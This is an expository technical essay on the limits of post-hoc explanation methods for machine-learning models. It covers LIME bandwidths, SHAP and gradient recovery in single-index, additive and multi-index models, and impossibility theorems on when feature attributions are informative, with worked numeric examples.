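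LIME's default neighbourhood is wide. A sample that differs from the input in the bins of k features gets a weight of exp(−k/(2ν²)), where the bandwidth ν is √(0.75d) by default. A sample that differs in all d features therefore gets a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches the input in every bin. At this setting, LIME's coefficients describe the model across the whole range of the data rather than near the input.

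Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend wide bandwidths and are satisfied with the default. They explained a model trained on wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the bandwidth. The coefficients levelled off at wide bandwidths and went to zero at very narrow ones.

Although they say their formula predicts the zeros, it can't in general, because they show that for linear models the coefficients do not depend on the bandwidth. As ν shrinks, the formula approaches the average output in the input's own cell minus the average in the cells that differ from it only in feature j. The zeros probably come from the small penalty in the software, which dominates when almost all the weights are tiny.

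The narrow limit is a better local explanation, since it compares inputs that differ in one feature at a time. It would also remove the artefact in the tree example. But LIME can't estimate it from a realistic number of samples. LIME draws 5,000 samples, and with ten features split into four bins each, only about one sample in a million falls in the input's own cell.

The right width depends on the purpose. A loan applicant who could reduce their debts by a few thousand dollars needs to know the model's average slope over that range, rather than its gradient at their current debts. Once the range is set, one can check a surrogate's fit on perturbed inputs that were not used to fit it. Han and colleagues recommend this check, which is routine in machine learning, but know of no implementation of LIME that includes it.

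### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. They define a statistic of a function as any rule that takes a function, a distribution and an input, and returns a short list of numbers. Gradients, LIME and SHAP fit this definition, as do error rates and measures of fairness. In their sense, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear.

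They believe many explanation methods fail this requirement. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important for a prediction, but different methods give very different answers, so the methods cannot all formalise the same concept. Counterfactual explanations do better because they answer a clear question about what would have to change to get a different prediction.

Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a formal quantity captures an intuitive concept. The first is to show that independent attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent, as happened with definitions of computability. The agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME is a modest example, although it depends on normal sampling and a function without jumps. The second is to list the properties that any formalisation must have and prove that only one quantity has them all. Coefficient recovery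 could be one of those properties, but it is far too weak to identify a single quantity by itself. The gradient and SmoothGrad both recover the coefficients of every linear model, yet for x³ at zero the gradient is 0 and SmoothGrad returns 3s².

However, methods can disagree even when each has a clear interpretation. The mean and the median, which Bordt and colleagues use as examples of statistics that people know how to interpret, can differ widely on skewed data such as incomes. For a model without jumps, C-LIME's coefficient can also be interpreted clearly, as the average slope over normally distributed changes of a stated size. That average doesn't settle the vaguer question of which features are important.

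Even statistics with a clear interpretation are easy to misread. Scientists often take a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and Bordt and colleagues see a similar mistake in assuming that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant to the prediction. The gradient of x³ is zero at x = 0, for example, even though the function depends on x. They also doubt that benchmarks can provide interpretations, since nobody would choose between the mean and the median by testing them on a collection of datasets. Benchmarks can still detect when software computes the wrong number, and linear models are useful for this because the right number is known.

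The main alternative they consider is that explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions, and so help users trust or understand a model in general. They regard the resemblance as superficial and doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust. They recommend asking specific questions instead, and using a direct measure when one exists. For instance, someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should compute a measure of fairness rather than try to infer it from a surrogate's coefficients.

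## For which nonlinear models does some form of recovery survive?

The coefficients of a linear surrogate depend on where we sample a nonlinear model, but for some kinds of model, an explanation can still recover a fixed part of the model's formula. The table lists four such cases.

| Model | What an explanation can recover | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Single-index: a curve applied to one weighted sum | The ratios between the weights | Normally distributed inputs |
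| Additive: a sum of one-feature functions | Each feature's function, minus its average | No interactions |
| Multi-index: a function of a few weighted sums | The directions that affect the output | Few such sums |
| A network that is linear for each input | The coefficients the network used for that input | The network's design |

### One weighted sum and an unknown curve

A single-index model has the form y = g(a·x), where a·x is the weighted sum a1x1 + … + adxd and g is an unknown curve. Logistic regression is an example, with an S-shaped g. No method can recover more than the direction of a, meaning the ratios between the weights, because we could double every weight and stretch g to compensate without changing the model.

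For someone who can query the model, the direction is easy to find. The gradient is g′(a·x) times a, so it points along a at every input where g′ is not zero. An analyst who has only data, and doesn't know g, seems to face a harder problem. Yet ordinary linear regression solves it if the inputs are normally distributed, a result that Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, trace to work by Brillinger in 1983. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give a short proof, which runs as follows with z = a·x and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features:

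1. Split each feature into a multiple of z and a remainder that is uncorrelated with z. The multiple is cov(xj, z)/var(z).
2. Normally distributed variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The remainder is therefore independent of g(z), and only the multiple of z contributes to the feature's covariance with the output.
3. The covariances of the features with z are Σa, so their covariances with the output are λΣa, where λ = cov(z, g(z))/var(z).
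4. Regression multiplies these covariances by Σ⁻¹, which leaves λa.

The slopes are therefore the weights times a single number. By Stein's identity, that number is also the average slope of g.

For example, if a = (3, −2), g(z) = z³, and the inputs are independent standard normals, then z has variance 9 + 4 = 13. Its covariance with z³ is E[z⁴] = 3 × 13² = 507, so λ = 507/13 = 39. The regression slopes are therefore 39 × (3, −2) = (117, −78), which are in the same ratio as the coefficients in a, although the model is far from linear.

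With g(z) = z², the covariance is E[z³] = 0 and the regression slopes are (0, 0). The parabola falls as much on the left as it rises on the right, so its average slope is zero and the regression loses all information about a. If we centre the inputs on (2, 1) instead, z averages 4, the average slope of z² is 8, and the regression returns (24, −16).

An increasing curve always has a positive λ. Balabdaoui and Thanei tested a curve that combines an increasing term with a symmetric one, z³/k + kz⁴, using 10 correlated features. The regression estimated the direction well for small k, where the increasing term dominates, but poorly for large k, where the curve is almost symmetric. With unlimited data the direction would be right for every k, but the symmetric term adds a lot of noise to a finite sample.

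Step 2 fails for most other distributions, but it still holds if the expected value of each feature, given z, is a linear function of z. Elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipses, meet this condition. Independent features generally don't unless they are normal. The next table gives the slopes for (3x1 − 2x2)³ when the two features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

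| Distribution of each feature | Slopes | Size of the first slope relative to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 117, −78 | 1.50 |
| Uniform | 84.6, −68.4 | 1.24 |
| −1 or 1, equally likely | 63, −62 | 1.02 |

The last row has only four possible inputs. On all four, (3x1 − 2x2)³ equals 63x1 − 62x2, so no amount of data could distinguish the two models. Balabdaoui and colleagues assume continuous inputs for this reason.

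An explanation method has an advantage over the analyst here because it generates its own inputs. C-LIME samples the model with normal noise, so it satisfies the assumption however the real data are distributed. LIME loses this advantage because it uses on/off switches instead.

The direction is less useful when there are thousands of features and only a few matter. The lasso adds a penalty to least squares that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Geneticists often use it to select genes, although they have little reason to think the true relationship is linear. *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* (Neykov, Liu and Cai, 2015) proves that the lasso can still select the right features when the relationship is nonlinear. If s of p features have non-zero weights, the lasso finds them with high probability once the number of cases is a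 large enough multiple of s log(p − s). For 40 relevant genes among 1,000, that expression is about 275. The lasso also finds the signs of the weights, though all of them are reversed if λ is negative.

The proof requires normally distributed inputs, a non-zero λ, and relevant weights that are not too small. It also requires that the irrelevant features are not too easy to predict from the relevant ones. If we regress an irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1. Groups of closely correlated genes can easily violate this condition. Where the conditions hold, other algorithms can't do much better than the lasso. For a broad class of increasing curves, Neykov and colleagues show that every algorithm fails at least half the time if the number of cases is below some smaller multiple of s log(p − s).

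They also suggest transforming the output before the regression for some curves with λ = 0. For example, λ is zero when z has variance 1 and g(z) = z³ − 3z. Replacing the output with 1 when it exceeds 2, and with 0 otherwise, makes it an increasing function of z. But no transformation helps with z² when the inputs are centred on zero, because z and −z always produce the same output.

### Additive models

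In an additive model, f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), each feature has its own curve. SHAP recovers these curves by the same argument as for the contributions in a linear model, and the SHAP value of xi is

fi(xi) − average of fi. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this for the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, and there it holds however strongly the features depend on each other. The version that respects correlations recovers the curves only if the features are independent.

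They checked the result on an additive model trained to predict travel times. For one feature, whose curve was a step function, they plotted the values from the standard SHAP software over the curve, and the points lay almost exactly on it. This is only one feature, but it shows that the software's approximations don't always break the guarantee. It also shows how different SHAP values are from gradients, since the gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere.

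Even for an additive model, a single explanation gives only one point on each feature's curve, so a user needs many explanations to see the curve's shape. One SHAP value can be uninformative about what the model does at other inputs. For example, in the model 3x1 − 2x2², with features that average 0 and have variance 1, the SHAP value of x2 is 2 − 2x2². This is zero at x2 = 1, yet raising x2 to 2 would lower the output by 6.

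If the model has interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved. For the model h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2 at the input (2, 1), with independent features, the results are:

| Average of the data | x1's own effect | x2's own effect | Interaction | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | −2 | 8 | 10, 2 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7, 0 |

In the first row, the SHAP value of 10 includes half of the interaction, but this can't be seen from the value alone. The second row shows that the split between the features' own effects and their interaction also depends on the data. In an additive model, changing the data only shifts each curve up or down.

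Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP so that it also assigns values to groups of up to n features. These extended values recover any model whose interactions each involve at most n features. For h, n = 2 is enough, and the explanation then consists of the three separate effects in the table. The computation grows quickly with the number of features, because their implementation evaluates every subset of them. Sampling error also makes recovery harder. On a checkerboard function that depends on three features jointly, they could estimate the interaction precisely. With seven features, they could detect it but not measure it well, and small samples produced spurious effects involving fewer features.

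### A few directions among many

A multi-index model depends on the features only through a few weighted sums. It has the form g(Ax), where each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one sum. By the chain rule, its gradient at any input is Aᵀ∇g(Ax), a combination of the rows of A. Gradients at different inputs may point in different directions, but they all lie in the space that these rows span.

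Averaging the gradients gives only one direction, and they may cancel, as they do for z². The average gradient outer product avoids the cancellation. It is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the partial derivatives with respect to xj and xk:

M = E[∇m(x)∇m(x)ᵀ] = Aᵀ E[∇g(Ax)∇g(Ax)ᵀ] A.

The eigenvectors of M with non-zero eigenvalues span the relevant directions, provided that g varies along each of them. For (3x1 − 2x2)² with standard normal inputs, the gradient is 2z(3, −2), and M is 52 times the matrix with rows (9, −6) and (−6, 4). Its only non-zero eigenvalue has eigenvector (3, −2). M therefore gives the ratio of the coefficients, which regression did not recover, but it doesn't determine their overall sign, because (−3, 2) is also an eigenvector.

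When a model depends on two or more directions, even the ratios between weights can't be recovered. The product x1x2 is a function of x1 and x2, but it also equals ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4, which is a function of their sum and difference. Both descriptions are correct, and both pairs of directions span the same plane. The matrix identifies that plane, but no set of weights within it is the "true" one.

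An analyst who has data but not the true function has to estimate the gradients. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that this doesn't require an accurate model. They fit a kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a new case's similarity to the training cases, and compute M from its gradients. Suppose there are 100 features and the true function is the cube of one weighted sum. Ignoring constants, accurate prediction takes about 100³ = 1,000,000 cases, but about 100^1.5 = 1,000 are enough to find the direction of the weights. With 1,000 cases the fitted model still predicts poorly, so M describes the process that generated the data better than the model's predictions do.

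The theorem applies to features that are −1 or 1 and requires the relevant directions to be spread over many features. This excludes cases like (3x1 − 2x2)³, where the direction cannot be identified from inputs of −1 and 1. A weighted sum of many small terms is nearly normal even when each term is not, so the assumption behind Brillinger's result approximately holds.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose a stronger connection for neural networks. They conjecture that WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix of a layer in a trained network, is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's inputs. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first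 layer of networks trained on photographs of faces, it was above 0.97 on four tasks.

The matrix can show what a network relies on. One of their networks detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, but the diagonal of the matrix was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. This is a good result for a method that recovers no coefficients, and the team confirmed it by changing the images rather than by judging whether the explanation looked right.

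The conjecture does not hold in general. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove it only in restricted settings, such as training on a single example, taking a single step of gradient descent, or keeping all layers but one fixed. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) adds a proof for convolutional networks, again for one step. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give a counterexample, a network that computes max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) exactly. Its weights scale all directions equally, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. With inputs spread evenly around zero, M is proportional to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and no power of M is proportional to the identity. Both matrices show that both features matter. But the leading eigenvector of M is (1, 1), which could suggest that the network responds mainly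 to the sum of the features, although it processes them separately.

The matrix M can also improve explanations of single predictions. *AGOP-IxG* removes the directions of M with small eigenvalues, multiplies the gradient by the resulting matrix, and then multiplies by the input's distance from the average. On data from a linear rule with 15 irrelevant features, it gave those features 7% of the total attribution, compared with 30% for gradient times input.

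However, the method does not recover coefficients in general. For a linear model with one output, M is wwᵀ, so multiplying the gradient w by M only rescales it. With three classes, M mixes the weights of all three, so the result for one class is usually not proportional to that class's weights. The method does better than gradient times input here because it is judged against the rule that generated the data, and the filter removes some of the noise that the network learned.

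### Networks that are linear for each input

Instead of searching for coefficients in a finished network, designers can build a network that produces them. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, whose output is

constant + c1(x)x1 + … + cd(x)xd.

One part of the network computes the coefficients c1(x), …, cd(x) from the input. The last step multiplies each coefficient by its feature and adds up the results. The features in the sum have to be ones that people can interpret, but they can differ from those the network uses to compute the coefficients. Earlier designs called self-explaining networks also learned the features in the sum, which Lobet and Chiaromonte criticise for adding a second black box.

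They argue that explanations from LIME or SHAP are rationalisations after the fact, whereas these coefficients are what the network actually used to build its prediction. That is true, but it guarantees less than it seems to. The model h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2 can be written as

(3 + 4x2)x1 − 2x2 or 3x1 + (4x1 − 2)x2.

At (2, 1), the first version has coefficients 7 and −2, and the second has 3 and 6. Both give the output 12. Two networks could compute h in these two ways and agree on every input, so the coefficients describe one way of calculating the function rather than the function itself.

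They also don't show what would happen if a feature changed. In the second version the coefficient of x1 is 3, but raising x1 by one raises the output by 7, because the coefficient of x2 also rises. A varying coefficient is close to the gradient only if all the coefficients are nearly constant around the input.

Such a network may not recover the coefficients even when its output is linear. If its coefficients on x1 and x2 are 3 + x2 and −2 − x1, the extra terms cancel and its output is 3x1 − 2x2 at every input. At (2, 1), however, its coefficients are 4 and −4 rather than 3 and −2.

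Lobet and Chiaromonte found a similar problem in practice. They trained PiNets to detect triangles in simple artificial images, where a good explanation should highlight the triangles. A version with a crude final stage classified the images accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. The standard version, which preserves the layout of the image when it builds its coefficients, located them much better. It also beat Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method for image networks, when the researchers compared raw scores. When they tuned a cut-off for the scores, PiNets needed additional training techniques to match Grad-CAM.

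Training on more precise targets may help. In a second experiment, a PiNet was trained to predict the number of flooded pixels in satellite images, without labels for their locations. Its coefficients produced a usable map of the water. The map's overlap with the true flooded area, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a network trained on pixel-by-pixel maps. The coefficients were informative because the network had to locate the water to count the flooded pixels. The formula alone doesn't make coefficients informative, since any function can be written that way if the coefficients can vary freely.

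### Do trained networks meet these assumptions?

Many trained models are far from additive, as the earlier figures on interactions indicate. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features per effect, weighted by effect size, for four types of classifier, none of them neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers relied heavily on interactions, but additive models were nearly as accurate on the same four datasets and often more accurate than nearest neighbours. On tabular data, it may therefore be easier to train an additive model, for which SHAP has a guarantee, than to explain a model with unnecessary interactions.

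There is better evidence, in some settings, that networks depend on few directions. Tansley and colleagues cite work on networks with several linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer. When these networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, their outputs vary mainly along a few input directions, and adding linear layers strengthens this effect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of pixels that mattered most to a network trained on faces, and new networks trained on those pixels alone were often more accurate than the original. This shows that a few pixels are enough for the task, although the original network may have used others too.

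The ordinary networks in *AGOP-IxG* are less encouraging. Each had 20 input features, and the paper counted the directions whose eigenvalues were at least 1% of the largest:

| Rule behind the data | Features in the rule | Directions the network used |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 2 |
| Nonlinear, with few relevant features | 5 | 12 |
| Mostly interactions | 6 | 19 |

On the last task, the network responded to almost every direction in its input, although 14 of the 20 features were noise. It had fitted its training labels perfectly, including their random errors, which probably explains the extra directions. So even a network trained on data with a simple structure may not have that structure itself.

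A ReLU network needs no special design to have coefficients, because its gradient provides them at almost every input, but they can change completely outside a tiny region around that input.

Users can test the other assumptions on a particular model. In a single-index model, the gradients at all inputs are parallel. In an additive model, the effect of raising one feature by a given amount doesn't depend on the others. In a multi-index model, M has few non-zero eigenvalues. One clear violation rules out a structure, but no finite number of checks can confirm it, because the model may behave differently at untested inputs.

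## What can an explanation rule out when the model may be arbitrarily complex?

Checking a model at a finite number of inputs cannot prove that it is additive or single-index, because it may behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, a gradient or SHAP value is computed for one input, so anyone who uses it to predict the output at another input must assume something about how the model behaves between the two. Two groups have proved how much depends on that assumption. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation rules out anything about the model's other outputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from it which way the output will move when a feature changes. These results limit what a user can infer from an explanation even if the software computes it without error, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem limits how accurate a simple explanation can be.

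### A ripple of 0.001

Take the linear model f(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 and add a tiny wave:

r(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 0.001 sin(10000x1).

The outputs of r and f never differ by more than 0.001, so they would look the same on a graph. But the slope of r in x1 is 3 + 10 cos(10000x1), which ranges from −7 to 13. At (2, 1), a gradient explanation gives x1 a slope of 11.1, and at (2.0003, 1) it gives −5.9. From either input, raising x1 by one raises the output of r by 3, to within 0.002.

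Both slopes are correct, but only over distances much shorter than one wave, which is about 0.0006 long. The guarantee that gradients return a linear model's coefficients applies to f but not r, even though the two are the same model for almost any practical purpose. Real networks have a similar problem, which SmoothGrad is meant to reduce.

Averaging removes this ripple. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its noisy copies of the input span hundreds of waves, so the cosine averages out and the expected explanation is 3 and −2. With only 50 copies, the typical error in the first number is about 1, because the individual slopes vary so much. C-LIME agrees with SmoothGrad given unlimited samples, but its typical error with 50 copies is only about 0.001, because it fits a line to the outputs, which the ripple barely affects.

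### When is an explanation informative?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues, turns the ripple into a general theory. The version of 30 November 2026 proves, for tabular data, one form of their conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations at every input. Their definition compares what a user knows before and after seeing the explanation:

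1. The user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as linear functions or decision trees.
2. The user sees the output at the input x0. This leaves only the functions in the class that have this output at x0.
3. The user sees the explanation at x0. This leaves only the functions that also have this explanation.
4. We draw a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some set of outputs on the sample was possible after step 2 but is impossible after step 3.

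They call a method informative for a class if this holds for every function in the class, at almost every input, once the sample is large enough. They call it fully uninformative if this fails for every function at almost every input, however large the sample.

For example, suppose a user knows that a model is linear and that its output at (2, 1) is 4. The model could be f = 3x1 − 2x2, but it could also be x1 + 2x2. At (3, 1), these models output 7 and 5. The gradient (3, −2) is informative because it rules out every linear model except f.

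Step 4 is needed because almost every explanation rules out some functions, but often without telling the user anything useful. A decision tree returns a constant in each box, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at x0 rules out trees with a split passing exactly through x0. But one could move that split very slightly without changing any of the tree's outputs on the sample, so the user has learned nothing about those outputs.

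An explanation passes this definition's test even if it restricts the outputs only in a tiny region around x0. Günther and colleagues treat passing as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient, so a failure is more significant than a pass.

How informative an explanation is depends on what the user knows as well as on the model. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient of f is uninformative even though f is linear. Such a user cannot tell whether a proof of coefficient recovery applies, because the proof requires the model to be linear. An explanation is also uninformative if the user already knows what it says, for example that the gradient is (3, −2) everywhere.

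### Gradients need a limit on curvature

Günther and colleagues first consider "noisy linear" functions, which are differentiable and stay within a distance ε of some linear function with bounded coefficients. The function r is one of them for any ε above 0.001. Gradients are fully uninformative for this class, however small ε is. The proof shows that the user can't rule out the outputs of any function g in the class that has the right output at x0:

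1. With probability 1, none of the sampled inputs is exactly x0, so some small ball around x0 contains none of them.
2. Build a new function that equals the explained model in a smaller ball around x0, equals g outside the larger ball, and joins the two smoothly in between.
3. The new function has the explained model's output and gradient at x0, and it has g's outputs on the whole sample.
4. If the ball is small enough, the new function also stays within ε of a linear function, so it belongs to the class.

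A few outputs of a noisy linear function still determine the underlying coefficients to within a small error, and the gradient adds no further information about them.

Günther and colleagues describe LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as variants of gradients, and note that many of their negative results extend to any explanation that can be derived from the gradient at x0. SmoothGrad can't be, because it also uses gradients at other inputs, and the result for noisy linear functions doesn't apply to it. By Stein's identity, the SmoothGrad explanation with unlimited noisy copies of the input equals the slope of a line fitted to the model's outputs. Ripples smaller than ε can shift that slope by at most 0.8ε/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If ε = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the shift is at most 0.008, so a user who receives a value of 3 knows that the underlying coefficient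 is between 2.99 and 3.01.

The main theorem on gradients covers broader classes:

| What the user knows about the model | Gradient explanations |
|---|---|
| It is differentiable | Fully uninformative |
| Its slopes are continuous and stay below a known limit | Fully uninformative |
| It is a polynomial | Fully uninformative |
| Its slopes and its curvature stay below known limits | Informative |
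| It is a polynomial with known limits on its degree and coefficients | Informative |

SmoothGrad does no better than the gradient when the user knows only that the model is differentiable. A narrow spike can change the model's output at a sampled input while hardly changing the average gradient, and a small adjustment elsewhere can cancel that small change in the average.

A limit on the slopes is not enough because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast, as it does in r. The limit has to apply to the curvature. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error in using it to predict the change in output is at most

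(β/2) × distance².

When β = 0, the model is linear and the gradient predicts every output exactly. When β = 1, the prediction for an input 0.5 away is off by at most 0.125.

But any finite limit satisfies the theorem's condition, even one far too high to be useful. The curvature of r reaches 0.001 × 10000² = 100,000. With β = 100,000, the slope of 11.1 at (2, 1) guarantees a rise in the output only for increases in x1 of up to about 0.0002. Gradients of r are informative to a user who knows this limit, but the information is useless for any realistic change. The theorem therefore separates classes with a known limit on complexity from classes without one, whereas we would naturally read the conjecture as separating simple models from complex ones.

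Günther and colleagues connect the theorem to work on image classifiers. Networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs often have gradients that people can interpret, as do networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs. The connection is loose, because limiting how fast the output changes limits only slopes, and that alone doesn't make gradients informative. These networks may also have low curvature, which would fit the theorem better.

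The provider of an explanation can also supply the missing limit for a single input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius and a rate, and changes by no more than that rate per unit of distance within the radius. Suppose an applicant learns that the slope at their input is 3 and changes by at most 1 per unit within a distance of 0.5. Raising the feature by 0.5 must raise the output by between 1.375 and 1.625. Locally stable gradients are informative even if the user otherwise knows only a limit on the slopes. A valid radius and rate are hard to find for a deep network, since computing gradients at many nearby inputs could miss a sharp change in slope between them.

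### SHAP on trees and additive models

Günther and colleagues prove that the version of SHAP that ignores correlations is fully uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though a SHAP value, unlike a gradient, depends on outputs across the whole input space. SHAP is informative if the user knows a limit on the depth.

The proof uses the way SHAP mixes feature values. To explain x0, it evaluates the model at inputs that take some of their values from x0 and the rest from the data. The SHAP values therefore depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. With two features, those inputs form a cross centred on x0. A random sample of continuous features will miss the cross with probability 1. A deep enough tree can then do three things at once:

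- return the explained model's outputs on the cross
- return any outputs it likes in tiny boxes around the sampled inputs
- adjust its output in some other region to keep the average unchanged.

Another model can have the same SHAP values at x0 as the explained model but arbitrary outputs on the sample. This argument doesn't cover data with yes/no features, because many sampled inputs would then share a feature value with x0.

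The result also holds for additive models whose one-feature functions are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each of those functions exactly, apart from its average. Suppose the SHAP value of x1 is 6 at x1 = 2. By the recovery theorem, the function for x1 is 6 above its average at that point. At x1 = 2.1, the function could have almost any value, because a narrow jump there hardly affects the average and a small change elsewhere in the function can offset that effect. The user needs an assumption about the function's shape to infer anything about x1 = 2.1.

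As with curvature, the positive result requires only that some limit on depth exists. Every trained tree has a finite depth, so it belongs to some class for which SHAP is informative. But the proof relies on a very large sample. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and the sample is so large that the tree needs every leaf to fit it, so no leaf is free to adjust the average. At a depth of 20, a tree can have about a million leaves, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a user would learn anything from SHAP about a few hundred other inputs.

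Correlated features can make an explanation uninformative even when the class of models is simple. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is informative for these functions if the data fill the whole square. But it is fully uninformative if x1 always equals x2, so that the data lie on the diagonal, and the user knows the average output is zero. SHAP evaluates the model at inputs where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data. Changing the function's outputs at those inputs can produce any possible SHAP explanation without changing any prediction on real data.

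### Other kinds of explanation, and more of them

Anchors and counterfactuals follow the same pattern. An anchor is a rule such as "income above $40,000 and no previous default", together with the percentage of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different decision. If the user doesn't know a limit on the tree's depth, an anchor is uninformative unless its percentage is 100%, and a counterfactual is uninformative unless it is the nearest one. A 100% anchor and a nearest counterfactual are informative even without a known limit because each determines the decision for every input in a region. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, software finds counterfactuals by heuristic search and can't guarantee that they are the nearest.

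Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, though for anchors they assume the rules do not overlap. A rich enough class of functions contains one that satisfies each explanation in its own tiny region and behaves differently everywhere else. Even if a user saw the gradient (3, −2) at 1,000 inputs, they could not rule out any output at a new input from the gradients alone.

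This standard requires certainty, but most people would accept less. Suppose a user guesses that a model is 3x1 − 2x2 and then finds that its outputs match the formula at 1,000 random inputs. If the model departed from the formula at 1% of inputs or more, the chance of 1,000 matches would be at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. So the model almost certainly follows the formula at more than 99% of inputs drawn in the same way, however complex the model is. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future research.

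However, the evidence in this calculation comes from the outputs. Gradients alone would be much weaker evidence, since a step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, no matter how much its output changes. An explanation can still suggest the formula. One gradient and one output are enough to propose 3x1 − 2x2, which the user can then test on other inputs.

### Which way will the output move?

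*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) concerns specific questions that people use attributions to answer. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score. A developer may want to know whether a model responds at all to a feature it should ignore.

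The theorems apply to attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, two of the three axioms that together determine the formula for linear models. The reference for completeness can be a single input, as before, or an average over a set of reference data. The proof uses the fact that, for additive models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign each feature the value of its own function minus that function's average over the reference data.

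Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises when x1 increases and that it falls. A decision rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models in the class, that it answers "rises" when the output does rise. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it answers "falls" when the output does fall. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class is rich enough, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

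A small example illustrates the main idea of the proof. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and we want to explain a prediction at x1 = 5. The table shows four possible functions of x1, each of which could be the whole model or one part of an additive model.

| Function | Value between 4 and 6 | Value elsewhere | SHAP value at 5 | Effect of raising x1 from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 − 5 | −2.5 | 2 | +1 |
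| B | 5 − x1 | −2.5 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | x1 − 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

All four functions equal 0 at x1 = 5, and the first three have an average of −2, so their SHAP value is 0 − (−2) = 2. Any decision rule must treat A and B the same, because it receives the same number for both. If it outputs "rises" with probability p for a SHAP value of 2, it is correct for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most 1.

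A developer looking for features that the model ignores has the same problem with functions C and D. C does not respond to small changes in x1 but has a SHAP value of 2, while D responds strongly but has a SHAP value of 0. These values are all correct. C's value is 2 because the function is 2 above its average at x1 = 5, and it is a mistake to read that as the effect of changing x1.

Integrated Gradients with a single reference input has the same problem. Its attribution for a one-feature function is the function's value at the input minus its value at the reference. If the reference is x1 = 0, A and B both get an attribution of 2.5.

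### How rich does the class have to be?

The proof needs a class of functions whose behaviour near the input does not determine their behaviour elsewhere. We can then choose any behaviour near the input and adjust the rest of the function until the attribution has the value we want. Some of the reference data must also lie outside the neighbourhood, or the adjustment would not affect the average. Neural networks satisfy the first condition because they can approximate piecewise linear functions, including those with pieces steep enough to imitate the jumps in the table.

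Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere. If x1 is 7 and its average is 5, its SHAP value is twice its coefficient. A SHAP value of −2 therefore means that the coefficient is −1 and that raising x1 lowers the output. The sign of the coefficient is clear unless x1 is exactly at its average.

The test can fail even for a class only slightly richer than this one. Suppose the user knows that the function for x1 either always rises or always falls. The function −x1 has a SHAP value of −7 − (−5) = −2 at x1 = 7. Another function equals 0.1x1 up to x1 = 9 and 0.1x1 + 22 beyond it. This function always rises, but its average is 2.7, so its SHAP value at 7 is also 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. A rising function and a falling one can therefore have the same attribution.

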